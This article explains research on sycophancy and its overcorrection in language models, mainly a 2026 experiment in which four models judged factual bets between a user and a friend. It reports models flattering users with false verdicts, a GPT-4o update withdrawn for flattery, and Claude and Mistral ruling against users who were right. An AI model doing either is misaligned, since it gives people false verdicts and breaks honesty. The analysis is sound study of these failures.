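# Overcorrection in language models when flattery would harm someone else

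## What flattery is, and what overcorrecting for it would mean

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to agree with, praise or side with its user more than the facts or merits support. For example, a user might bet a friend fifty dollars that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, then ask an assistant who won. The friend won, because Everest is taller. If the assistant says the user won, it pleases the user but costs the friend fifty dollars.

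Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, put bets of this kind to four models. Two leaned toward the user, as one would expect from most earlier work. The other two leaned toward the friend, but only when someone stood to lose a bet. Ben Natan and Tsur call this "moral remorse" and write that the models over-compensate. Whether that description is right depends on what counts as flattery and how much correction is too much.

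### Where agreement becomes sycophancy

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, about 94 percent of whom thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems. Most agreed that endorsing a user's mistaken claim is sycophantic, but far fewer thought the same of a gentle tone or softened criticism. Findings about sycophancy therefore depend partly on the test used. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes an answer, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests how models validate people who ask for personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. The mountain bet is among the least disputed kinds of case, since it involves a claim that anyone can check and an explicit verdict on it.

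Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. By this definition, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, and neither is being kind to her. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. The opposite fault would be giving too little weight to a user's word, or even to her evidence.

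One source of flattery is preference training, which means training a model on human or machine ratings of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. If raters like hearing their views confirmed, answers that confirm them will score higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that a match with the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness helped too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting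 replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the scoring models gave the agreeing replies higher scores on average. On the rest, selecting for high scores made models less sycophantic, so the procedure amplifies whatever the scores favour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o within days because it flattered people. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names those ratings as a likely contributor.

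### Who pays for it

Much flattery harms only the user. An assistant that overpraises a poem may leave the poet with a false idea of her talent. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 minus 12 is 5 and the model agrees. The user is left with a wrong answer, but the mistake need not affect anyone else.

The bet involves a third party, meaning someone other than the user who gains or loses depending on what the model says. Here the user's gain is exactly the friend's loss, which is why Ben Natan and Tsur describe flattery in this setting as having a "price". In ordinary requests, such as when a user asks whether he may keep a flatmate's deposit or wants help with a harsh message to his sister, the harm to the other person need not equal the user's benefit, and the model has only the user's side of the story. Syco-bench,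 an earlier set of four tests, includes one that measures how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) treats a positive value on this test as a sign of sycophancy, although the friend may suffer no harm beyond losing the argument.

When flattering a user would harm someone else, a model has two reasons not to do it, because the flattering verdict would be both false and unfair to the other person. But if the user is in the right, fairness to the other person doesn't require ruling against the user, and a model that does so anyway wrongs the user.

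A model can therefore err by siding with a user who is wrong (an error for the user) or against a user who is right (an error against the user). Vennemeyer and colleagues include both in a grid that crosses agreement and disagreement with correct and incorrect answers, and they call the second "incorrect disagreement". They also restrict their main analysis to questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. Without a check like this, a model that simply doesn't know the answer can appear to be flattering the user, or doing the opposite.

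### Why most scores cannot show an overcorrection

Most sycophancy scores measure flattery but not overcorrection. Shapira and colleagues' formal score, for example, is the average rate at which a model endorses the user's position on questions where that position is false. A model that contradicted every user about everything would get a perfect score of zero. Li and colleagues' rule has a similar gap. It counts a reply as sycophantic only if it shifts toward the user's cue, so a reply that shifts away from the cue, against the evidence, gets the same "not sycophantic" label as a sound reply. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) makes the general complaint that scales on which zero is best "can record improvement but not a change of sign".

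This can hide a lot. Suppose two models each judge 100 disputes between a user and a friend, and the user is right in 50 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors for the user (user wrong, 50 disputes) | 10 | 2 |
| Errors against the user (user right, 50 disputes) | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors | 12 | 12 |
| Flattery-only score | 20% | 4% |
| Times the model names the user | 58 | 42 |
| Signed score (errors for minus errors against) | +8 | −8 |

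Model B is no more accurate than Model A, but its mistakes harm the users instead of the friends, so the flattery-only score makes it look like a great improvement. A signed measure, meaning a score that can fall below zero, shows this shift. Ben Natan and Tsur's version counts how often a model names the user as the winner and subtracts half the number of trials, because the user is right in half of them. Model A scores 58 − 50 = 8, and Model B scores 42 − 50 = −8.

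Model B's negative score indicates anti-sycophancy, a net tilt against the user in which errors against the user outnumber errors for the user. Overcorrection is a change from a tilt toward the user to a tilt against the user. The change may come from a round of training or from a difference in the situation, such as the presence of a friend with money at stake. If Model B had always behaved as it does in the table, it would be anti-sycophantic but would not have overcorrected.

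A signed score can also hide errors that cancel out. A model with 20 errors in each direction scores zero despite judging badly, so both error counts need to be reported with the net score.

Negative scores do occur in current models. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares how often a model gives a certain answer when the user leans toward it and when the user leans away, and takes the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A model that answers yes 60 percent of the time to users who lean toward yes, and 30 percent of the time to users who lean toward no, would score about +0.3; with the percentages swapped, it would score −0.3. On contested questions from debate websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, at −0.06. Bhalla and Gligorić then tried a prompt that led the model through what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. The prompt brought most of the models close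 to zero, but Haiku scored between −0.08 and −0.37, depending on how certain the user sounded. They conclude that the prompt over-corrects models that already resist the user's lean.

Parikh measured 106 models on 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. The signed score is the change in a model's rate of agreement when the user replaces a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Parikh asks about both names so that any preference a model has between them cancels out. With this leading wording, 35 models agreed significantly less often and 8 agreed significantly more often. Claude Fable 5's rate of agreement fell by 32 points.

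Fable 5's negative result came from the wording "right?" and does not show that the model is set against its users. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, and the models that had resisted "right?" did not resist this. Parikh warns that a fixed test could "read as cured" on models whose training had targeted that phrasing, even while they still gave way to a user who asked more tentatively. The design also cannot distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose. Cat names and debate questions have no correct answers, so both studies measure which way a model leans, not how often it makes errors in the sense used here. Factual bets do have correct answers, though they are artificial.

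### Weighing a harm and reacting to a cue

Suppose a model does shift toward siding with the friend when money is at stake. It might be weighing the friend's loss sensibly, or it might be reacting merely to the fact that someone loses. Both can produce the same verdict in any one case, but their verdicts differ when the harm changes.

A calibrated trade-off is a judgment that shifts with the size and likelihood of the harm to each person, and goes no further than the merits support. Let *p* be the probability that the user is right, *F* what the friend loses if the verdict wrongly favors the user, and *U* what the user loses if it wrongly favors the friend. A verdict for the user has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and a verdict for the friend has an expected loss of *p* × *U*. The first is smaller whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *U*). If the friend has nine times as much to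 lose, the user's case should be more than 90 percent likely to be right to justify a verdict for the user. A user who is certainly right should get the verdict however much the friend has to lose. The threshold drops as the friend has less to lose, and falls to zero if only the user has anything to lose.

In an even bet, *F* equals *U* and the threshold is one half, whether the stake is five dollars or five thousand. Bigger stakes give a fair judge reason to check the facts more carefully, but no reason to prefer the friend.

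Reactive compensation is a push against the user that is triggered by a cue, such as a mention of someone who stands to lose, whatever the merits of the case. If the user has a bet with a friend, the push should be about the same size whether the friend stands to lose five dollars or five thousand. The model should also push against some users who are plainly right. A good test is to remove the harm but keep the cue, for example by having the user describe a bet that both friends have called off. A calibrated model would then make no allowance for the friend, but a reactive one would still push against the user. Deleting the bet from the prompt is much less informative because it removes both the harm and the cue, so the lean toward the friend should disappear under either account.

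Neither account requires a model to feel anything, although in ordinary English a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain and "remorse" is a painful emotion. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs because intent is rarely observable, and Ben Natan and Tsur state in a footnote that their use of the term implies no intent. Here, "remorse", "compensation" and "siding with" also describe only what models do. The question is why a model stops favouring its user when someone else would be harmed. It may be taking that person's loss into account, or it may be overreacting to the loss and favouring that person more than the merits justify. The apparent change of sides may also come from some other bias in the test.

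## The bet experiment: a user, a friend and one winner

Ben Natan and Tsur had each model judge bets like the one about Kilimanjaro and Everest. They object that earlier tests of sycophancy often put manipulative language into their prompts, which introduces its own biases. Their own prompts only report who said what, so the only cue for favouring the user is that one person is "I" and the other is "my friend".

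### A hundred questions with a tempting wrong answer

The questions come from *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether language models repeat popular errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, choosing ones that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model they tried answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Questions like these suit a bet because a real person might put money on the wrong answer.

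Ben Natan and Tsur used 100 of the questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. TruthfulQA's makers introduced this two-answer format in January 2025 in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. The older multiple-choice format listed the right answer with four or five wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. For the new format, the makers hand-picked a wrong answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, resembled the right answer in length and form.

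The TruthfulQA question set has flaws. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six features of style, such as whether an answer opens with a negation, to tell right answers from wrong ones without looking at the questions. This worked 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some questions are also debatable. One asks for the happiest place on earth, with Finland as the right answer and Disneyland as the wrong one. Ben Natan and Tsur concede that the asker could mean either a formal ranking or the park's slogan, but they kept TruthfulQA's official answers.

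Neither flaw should push the verdicts toward the user or the friend, because every question appears in four versions. The user says Finland and the friend says Disneyland, or the other way round, and in each case either person may come first. A model that always answers Disneyland sides with the user in the two versions where the user said Disneyland and with the friend in the other two. All four verdicts are wrong, but the user still wins two of the four bets, as she would if the model always gave the official answer. A model that always picked whoever came last would also side with the user twice.

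Neither ignorance nor a preference for one position therefore shifts the signed score.

### Five settings

The user-against-friend bet is the third of five settings. The others serve mostly as comparisons.

| Setting | Who gives an answer | What the model has to decide | What an unbiased model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free answer | Nobody | The answer to the question | Answers as well as its knowledge allows |
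| 2. Bet between two friends | Two friends of the user | Which friend wins | Names each friend half the time |
| 3. Bet between user and friend | The user and a friend | Whether the user or the friend wins | Names the user half the time |
| 4. "Am I right?" | The user, when a friend asks the question | Whether the user is right | Says yes half the time |
| 5. "Is my friend right?" | A friend, when the user asks the question | Whether the friend is right | Says yes half the time |

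In the third setting, the key sentence reads "I said that A while my friend said B" or "My friend said that B while I said A", with the actual answers in place of the letters. It contains no flattery, pleading or expression of confidence. The second setting has the same form, but both people are friends of the user, so the model can't please the user by picking a winner.

Ben Natan and Tsur sent each prompt to each model 50 times. The second, fourth and fifth settings have two versions of each question, which makes 10,000 prompts per model in each setting. The third has four versions, which makes 20,000. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero. At that setting a model mostly gives the same answer each time, so 50 repeats of one question provide much less evidence than 50 different questions.

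### The models, and how old they are

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. The paper came out on 21 January 2026. Sonnet 3.7 went out of service four weeks later, on 19 February, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Mistral deprecated its model on 27 February. Since September 2026, Google has offered the Gemini 2.5 models only to people who had already used them. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

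Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly on Anthropic's newer Claude models either, because Anthropic no longer lets developers set their temperature to zero. The results describe assistants from 2024 and 2025, and new tests would be needed to show whether later ones behave the same way.

It is also unclear which model produced the Gemini figures. Ben Natan and Tsur name Gemini 2.5 Pro in their abstract and conclusion but Gemini 2.5 Flash in their methods. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists them as separate models, both released on 17 June 2025.

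### When both bettors are friends

In the bet between two friends, a fair judge would name each friend 5,000 times out of 10,000. Claude's and GPT-4o's results did not differ statistically significantly from this. Gemini and Mistral favoured whichever friend came second, deviating from the expected result by 6.95 percent and 3.11 percent. If these are percentages of all verdicts, Gemini named the second friend about 5,695 times and Mistral about 5,311 times.

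This is a recency effect, a preference for whatever the prompt mentions last. Although unrelated to flattery, it can easily look like flattery if a test always puts the user's opinion last, and it could hide flattery if the test always puts the user's opinion first. The third setting therefore needed both orders.

### When the user is one of the bettors

The next table gives the percentage of trials in which each model sided with the user. A perfect judge would score 100 in the first two rows and 0 in the last two.

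| Order of the answers | Who is right | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User first, friend second | User | 81.64 | 80.12 | 84.42 | 89.0 |
| Friend first, user second | User | 83.92 | 89.04 | 85.22 | 99.0 |
| User first, friend second | Friend | 2.00 | 4.90 | 17.88 | 12.5 |
| Friend first, user second | Friend | 4.78 | 7.04 | 24.52 | 23.9 |

Averaging a model's error rates over the two orders shows which way it leans. When the user was right and came first, Claude sided with her in 81.64 percent of trials, an error rate of 18.36 percent. When she was right and came second, the error rate was 16.08 percent. Claude's average rate of errors against the user is therefore 17.2 percent. Its rate of errors in her favor is 3.4 percent, the average of 2.00 and 4.78. Since the user is right in half of the trials, the net tilt is half the difference between the two rates,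 or −6.9 percentage points, where the negative sign means a tilt against the user.

The same arithmetic gives the following figures for all four models if every verdict that did not go to the user counts as a verdict for the friend.

| | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the user (when the user is right) | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.2% | 6.0% |
| Errors for the user (when the user is wrong) | 3.4% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
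| Errors in all trials | 10.3% | 10.7% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of the errors that go against the user | 84% | 72% | 42% | 25% |
| Verdicts for the user (fair share: 50%) | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Net tilt, in points | −6.9 | −4.7 | +3.0 | +6.1 |

Claude named the user the winner in about 8,617 of its 20,000 trials, 1,383 fewer than a fair judge would. Mistral fell short of the fair number by 945, while GPT-4o exceeded it by 602 and Gemini by 1,220. Ben Natan and Tsur therefore describe GPT-4o and Gemini as sycophantic in this setting, and Claude and Mistral as anti-sycophantic.

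GPT-4o denied correct users their win 15.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Mistral and only two percentage points less often than Claude, though one might expect from these labels that correct users would do much better with GPT-4o. Gemini is the only one of the four models that rarely denied correct users their win.

The models differed more when the user was wrong. GPT-4o gave the user the win in about one of these trials in five and Gemini in nearly as many, while Mistral did so in one in seventeen and Claude in one in thirty. Claude and Mistral have negative scores largely because they made so few errors in the user's favor. The 17 percent is the part of Claude's result that needs fixing, since letting more wrong users win would have moved its net tilt closer to zero but made it a worse judge.

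Claude and Mistral were also the most accurate judges overall, with errors in 10 to 11 percent of trials, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4o. The number of errors against the user depends on both how many errors a model makes and what share of them favour the friend. This helps to explain how GPT-4o could lean toward its users and still make many errors against them, since its errors were frequent and only moderately tilted in the user's favour. Claude made fewer errors, but five out of six went against the user.

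Because of that imbalance, a verdict's reliability depends on whom it favors. Claude was right about 96 percent of the time when it ruled for the user but only about 85 percent of the time when it ruled for the friend, so roughly one in seven of the users it ruled against had actually won. Gemini showed the reverse pattern. It was right about 93 percent of the time when it ruled for the friend and about 84 percent of the time when it ruled for the user, so roughly one in six of the friends it ruled against had actually won.

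It is harder to say how many of Claude's errors against the user happened because the user was in the bet. Claude would have made some of them anyway, because it didn't know the answer or disagreed with the official one. If a neutral Claude would make errors in 10 percent of trials in each direction, then something about this setting added about seven points to its errors against the user and removed about seven points from its errors in the user's favor. The bet between two friends would be the natural place to find that neutral rate, but the tilt reported for it doesn't show the rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

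*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* judges that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model before Sonnet 3.7, probably came close to human performance on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA. If Sonnet 3.7 knew at least as much, ignorance alone probably doesn't explain its 17 percent error rate against correct users. But the hundred questions in the bet may have been harder than average, and choosing an answer from a list is a different task from judging a bet.

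### Speaking last

All four models sided with the user more often when the user's answer came second, so the net tilt depends on whose answer comes last. The difference appears in every pair of rows in the first results table, but for GPT-4o with a user who is right, it is less than a point and not statistically significant. Ben Natan and Tsur call the effect significant for all models in the running text and mention this exception only in the table's caption.

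| Net tilt, in points | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User first | −8.2 | −7.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| User second | −5.7 | −2.0 | +4.9 | +11.5 |

Gemini shows almost no bias towards the user when the user comes first (first row), but the strongest of the four models in the other order (second row). Mistral's tilt against the user is only slight in the second row. A researcher who tested only one order would therefore have underestimated the tilt in one of these models. Order changes the size of the tilt a good deal, but each model tilts in the same direction in both rows, so order can't explain why Claude and Mistral lean against the user.

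The models also differed in which users gained from coming second. With Mistral, it mainly helped users who were right, raising their wins from 80 to 89 percent, while users who were wrong gained only two points. With GPT-4o, it made almost no difference to users who were right but raised the wins of those who were wrong from 18 to 25 percent. With Gemini, both groups gained ten points or more, and users who came second won 99 percent of their bets when they were right and almost a quarter when they were wrong.

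When the user comes last, Gemini and GPT-4o's preference for the user adds to their preference for the last answer, and the combined bias is larger than either alone. Ben Natan and Tsur call this "constructive interference", a physics term for two waves that meet in step and make a bigger one. Claude and Mistral lean toward the friend, so when the user comes last, their preference for the last answer works against that lean, and in Mistral it cancels most of it.

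Ben Natan and Tsur also write that the two biases interact, which would usually mean that each strengthens the other. Their figures don't show whether this happens. In the bet between user and friend, Gemini named whoever came second in 55.4 percent of trials and Mistral in 52.8 percent, so the bias toward the last position was about 5.4 points for Gemini and 2.8 points for Mistral. If the 6.95 and 3.11 percent from the bet between two friends are shares of all verdicts, this bias was slightly weaker when the user took part, and the two biases merely add up. If they are instead shares of the expected 5,000 verdicts, they amount to 3.5 and 1.6 points, and the bias was stronger when the user took part.

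The abstract's claim that all models are biased toward the last answer also needs qualification. It holds for the bet between user and friend, but when both bettors were friends, only Gemini and Mistral showed a significant effect.

### "Am I right?"

Claude and Mistral might side against their users even when nothing is at stake. To test this, Ben Natan and Tsur removed the bet. In the fourth setting, a friend asks the user the question, the user answers, and the user then asks the model whether he is right. In the fifth, the user asks the question, the friend answers, and the user asks the model whether the friend is right. As before, the answer is correct in half of the trials.

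The measure is the share of yes answers to "Am I right?" minus the share of yes answers to "Is my friend right?". Some models may say yes too readily to any question of this form, but that should raise both shares and cancel out in the subtraction. If Claude and Mistral were generally biased against their users, they should have said yes more often about the friend, making the difference negative.

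The tilt against the user disappeared in both models, and the remaining differences favoured the user, as they did for GPT-4o and Gemini. Ben Natan and Tsur relate this to Hong and colleagues' 2025 study of debates, in which having a model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 percent. Both results suggest that models treat a claim more favourably when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else.

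An error in the paper's text makes it unclear how firmly this holds for Claude and Mistral separately. Ben Natan and Tsur write that GPT, Gemini and Claude showed significant sycophancy in these settings, but the same sentence says Claude's was within the margin of error. One of the two mentions of Claude must mean Mistral. Either correction makes equal sense, so we can't tell which of the two models significantly favoured the user when no bet was involved and which did not.

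The difference in yes answers is also less informative than the error rates from the bet. Suppose yes is the correct answer for 50 of 100 users and 50 of 100 friends. If one model answers yes to 56 users and 50 friends, and another to 50 users and 44 friends, both have a difference of six points, but the first answers yes to users too often and the second answers yes to friends too rarely. So the bet and the "Am I right?" questions can be compared on the direction of the lean, but not on its size.

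### What "moral remorse" refers to

Claude and Mistral lean toward the user when agreement harms nobody, but when it would make a friend lose a bet, they lean toward the friend by more than fairness would require. Ben Natan and Tsur call this contrast "moral remorse."

This description fits only a model that leans toward its user in ordinary questions and against its user in the bet. A model with no lean in ordinary questions would have no sycophancy to compensate for. That may be true of one of the two models, because its lean toward the user was too small to tell from chance. The abstract's claim that all four models are sycophantic in the ordinary setting is therefore stronger than the results support.

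Every prompt in the experiment was separate, and no model had flattered the user before it judged a bet. The word "remorse" is therefore also misleading in suggesting that a model first flatters and then makes up for it. Ben Natan and Tsur compared answers to prompts with a bet and prompts without one. The prompts differ in more than the friend's loss, since the "Am I right?" questions contain only one person's answer and ask for a yes or no. Ben Natan and Tsur guess that RLHF and the way human raters understand fairness produced the over-compensation, and they leave the question to future work.

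## Three explanations: compensation, fair weighing and measurement error

Ben Natan and Tsur's guess about why Claude and Mistral leaned against their users is one of three explanations that fit their results. The models may instead have weighed the friend's interest fairly, or the lean may come from how the prompts ask the question. Ben Natan and Tsur argue for neither alternative, so the case for each still has to be made.

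### A push triggered by a visible loser

Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that developers' guidance to raters about "fairness" pulls models strongly toward "social equity". They don't spell out the steps, but one possibility starts with a rater who compares two replies about a dispute and can't check the facts. She can still see that one reply leaves somebody worse off, and if her instructions stress fairness, she may mark it down. The scoring model that learns from her choices may then learn only to give low scores to replies in which the user wins at someone else's expense. An assistant trained on those scores would avoid siding with the user even when the user was right.

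Developers worry about lessons that spread in this way. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a model taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might come to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. They also list mistakes that would make Claude overcautious, including misjudging a request as harmful because of "superficial features rather than careful consideration". They have unhelpful replies in mind, but pushing against every user whose friend might lose out would be the same kind of mistake.

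The guess has two weak points. First, a verdict for the friend costs the user money just as visibly as a verdict for the user costs the friend, so the trigger would have to be a loser other than the user. Second, GPT-4o was also trained on human ratings and leaned toward its users, so Anthropic and Mistral would need to have guided their raters differently or used the ratings differently. Ben Natan and Tsur present no rating data or guidelines that could settle this.

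The compensation explanation still makes testable predictions. Overcorrection should appear whenever a prompt mentions another person who stands to lose, whether that person is a friend, a stranger or a landlord. Its size should hardly depend on how much that person would lose. It should be weaker or absent in the same model before preference training, which a developer could check. It should also occur without an earlier misdeed, unlike moral cleansing in people, where a bad deed is supposed to make a later good one more likely.

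A strong push against the user would produce wrong verdicts even when the user is plainly right, such as when she has bet that Everest is taller than Kilimanjaro. A weak push would change the verdict only in close cases. Errors against plainly right users would therefore be good evidence for compensation, but their absence would rule out only a strong push.

### A judge who favours neither side

Fair weighing starts from the idea that people shouldn't get a better verdict just because they are the ones asking. The judge should count the user's loss and the friend's loss equally and choose the verdict with the smaller expected harm.

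Under a calibrated trade-off, the judge names the user as right when her chance of being right exceeds *F* / (*F* + *U*), where *F* and *U* are the harm a wrong ruling would do to the friend and the user, respectively. If the two harms are equal, the judge names whoever is more likely to be right.

The money at stake in a bet between two people never justifies favoring one side, because a wrong ruling costs either person the same amount, even at uneven odds. Suppose the user puts up $50 against the friend's $100. If the judge wrongly rules for the user, the friend pays $100 when he should have collected $50, so he is $150 worse off. If the judge wrongly rules for the friend, the user pays $50 when she should have collected $100, so she is also $150 worse off.

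*F* can exceed *U* only if something other than the amount of money differs. For example, if the friend is out of work, losing $150 might hurt him twice as much as it would hurt the user. The threshold would then rise to two thirds. In the next table, the user's loss counts as 1 and the friend's as 2.

| Chance that the user is right | Expected loss if the judge names the user | Expected loss if the judge names the friend | Verdict | Verdict if the losses were equal |
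|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.40 | Friend | Friend |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Friend | User |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.70 | User | User |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.95 | User | User |

The friend's greater need changes the verdict only when the user's chance of being right lies between one half and two thirds. Fair weighing therefore predicts that any lean toward the friend will appear only on questions the model is unsure about.

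In the bet experiment, the user holds the right answer in half the prompts and the wrong one in the other half. A model that gives Finland a 60 percent chance of being the happiest place on earth and Disneyland 40 percent, but needs two-thirds confidence to rule for the user, will name the friend whichever answer the user gave. Half of those rulings are wrong, and all the errors go against the user. If errors balance on all the other questions, the share of questions like this one equals the gap between the two error rates. For Claude, that gap is 17.2 minus 3.4 percent, or about 14 of the 100 questions, and for Mistral it is about 9.

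Those numbers are believable. When Ben Natan and Tsur asked the same questions with no bet and no suggested answers, Claude answered 87.5 percent correctly and Mistral 81.5 percent, so each had trouble with a dozen questions or more, though a model can be wrong without being unsure. GPT-4o also answered 81.5 percent correctly but leaned toward its users, so hard questions alone don't make a model lean toward the friend. The model must also need more than even odds that the user is right before it rules for the user.

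This account fits badly with Ben Natan and Tsur's remark that, once the prompts supplied answers, the models were correct "for all questions and in most repetitions". Taken literally, the remark means there is no question on which the friend always wins. But the paper doesn't give counts for individual questions, and the remark may only be a loose summary.

Fair weighing has more trouble explaining why a judge would want more than even odds when both sides have the same amount at stake. The best defence is probably that the friend isn't there to object. A user who gets a wrong ruling can ask for reasons and perhaps have the model correct itself, whereas the friend hears only the result. If users got half of the wrong rulings against them reversed, the expected loss from such a ruling would fall by half, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. But the friend can also look up the height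 of a mountain, and he doesn't have to pay just because a chatbot said the user won. The prompts also contain no hint that one person could appeal more easily than the other. With the stakes as described, a fair judge would use a threshold of one half, so if the lean is real, the merits don't justify at least some of it.

One could also object that an assistant shouldn't be impartial at all, because it works for the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe long-term users the kind of duties a trustee owes a beneficiary, including loyalty. Lange writes about how developers treat users, not how an assistant should judge a dispute between a user and her friend. But suppose someone extended the idea to such disputes and counted the user's loss double. At equal stakes, the threshold for siding with the user would drop from one half to one third,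 so the assistant would side with a user who had a 40 percent chance of being right. Such loyalty would make Claude's errors against its users look worse, but it still wouldn't justify siding with a user who was plainly wrong.

### What the developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the people whose instructions Claude should act on its "principals". They include the user, but not a friend the user mentions. Anthropic still wants Claude to give weight to the interests of other people, "such as third parties in the conversation". In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side "but without representing their interests".

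When Claude helps a user buy a used car, it is on the buyer's side and only has to avoid mistreating the seller. When a user asks who won a bet with a friend, she wants a fact, and Claude has no side to take. Anthropic doesn't discuss bets, but it rules out white lies and tells Claude to avoid sycophancy that isn't in the user's genuine interest. Together, these rules imply that Claude should name whoever won, without favoring the user or her friend.

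OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more explicit about facts. The October 2025 version states that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it, and that a model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. The height of Everest is the same whether the user or the friend gave the correct figure, so leaning toward either of them would break the rule. The document also lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's goals, but a lost bet between friends would rarely be serious.

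OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a model is unsure who won the bet, an honest hedge would often protect both bettors. But the example prompt that Ben Natan and Tsur print ends with "Answer with one word: You or Friend!", which doesn't allow a hedge. Some of what looks like a lean toward the friend could therefore be caution that the model had no other way to express. However, OpenAI's guidance on hedging gives no reason for that caution to favour the friend. When OpenAI tells models to consider the impact of wrong information, it mentions only consequences "to the user".

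On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as organised around five values. One of them is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That wording covers people other than the user, but it doesn't specify how much a friend's loss should count against the user's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new version is much like the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. One such case would be a dispute in which the user is 60 percent likely to be right and the friend has twice as much to lose.

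These documents can be used to judge the verdicts, but they can't explain them. Both companies published the versions quoted here after the four models in the experiment had come out. Models also don't always behave as their developers' documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of that gap, cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example, since the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

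### A quirk of the test

The lean may also be unrelated to the friend's loss. Small changes of wording can reverse a score of this kind, as Parikh found when models that resisted "right?" yielded to "I've settled on Luna". Ben Natan and Tsur balanced who held the right answer and who came first in the story, but not the labels. "You" always meant the user and "Friend" always meant the friend, so if a model is more inclined to write one of these words than the other, that preference affects the score.

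A model might prefer "Friend" because the instruction addresses the model, so "You" could momentarily refer to the assistant. "Friend" also comes last in the options, and Ben Natan and Tsur describe no version with the options reversed. All four models favoured the bettor who came last. If they also favour the option that comes last, every prompt in the user-against-friend bet gives the friend a small advantage. This can't be the full explanation, because Gemini had the strongest preference for the last bettor and still leaned toward the user. It could be part of the explanation for Mistral, whose lean was smaller than Claude's.

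Replies that name neither person would have a similar effect. The score is how often a model names the user, so a reply such as "Neither" or "It depends" lowers it as much as naming the friend does. Claude's two error rates would be the same as those published if it had named nobody in about 14 percent of trials and been even-handed in the rest. For Mistral, the figure is about 9 percent. These figures match those for the uncertain questions above because a refusal and a verdict for the friend have the same effect on the published percentages. Fourteen percent seems high when the prompt allows only two one-word answers, but Ben Natan and Tsur don't report how many replies named neither person, and a few percent would account for a fair part of the lean.

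Chance may also have played a role, at least for Mistral. The significance test treats all 20,000 replies as independent, although they come from only 100 questions. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same verdict on a question when the same person is right, Mistral would have ruled wrongly against the user on about 15 questions and against the friend on about 6. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. Claude's split would be about 17 to 3, which would happen by chance only about 0.25 percent of the time. A different set of 100 questions might therefore have removed Mistral's lean, but probably not Claude's.

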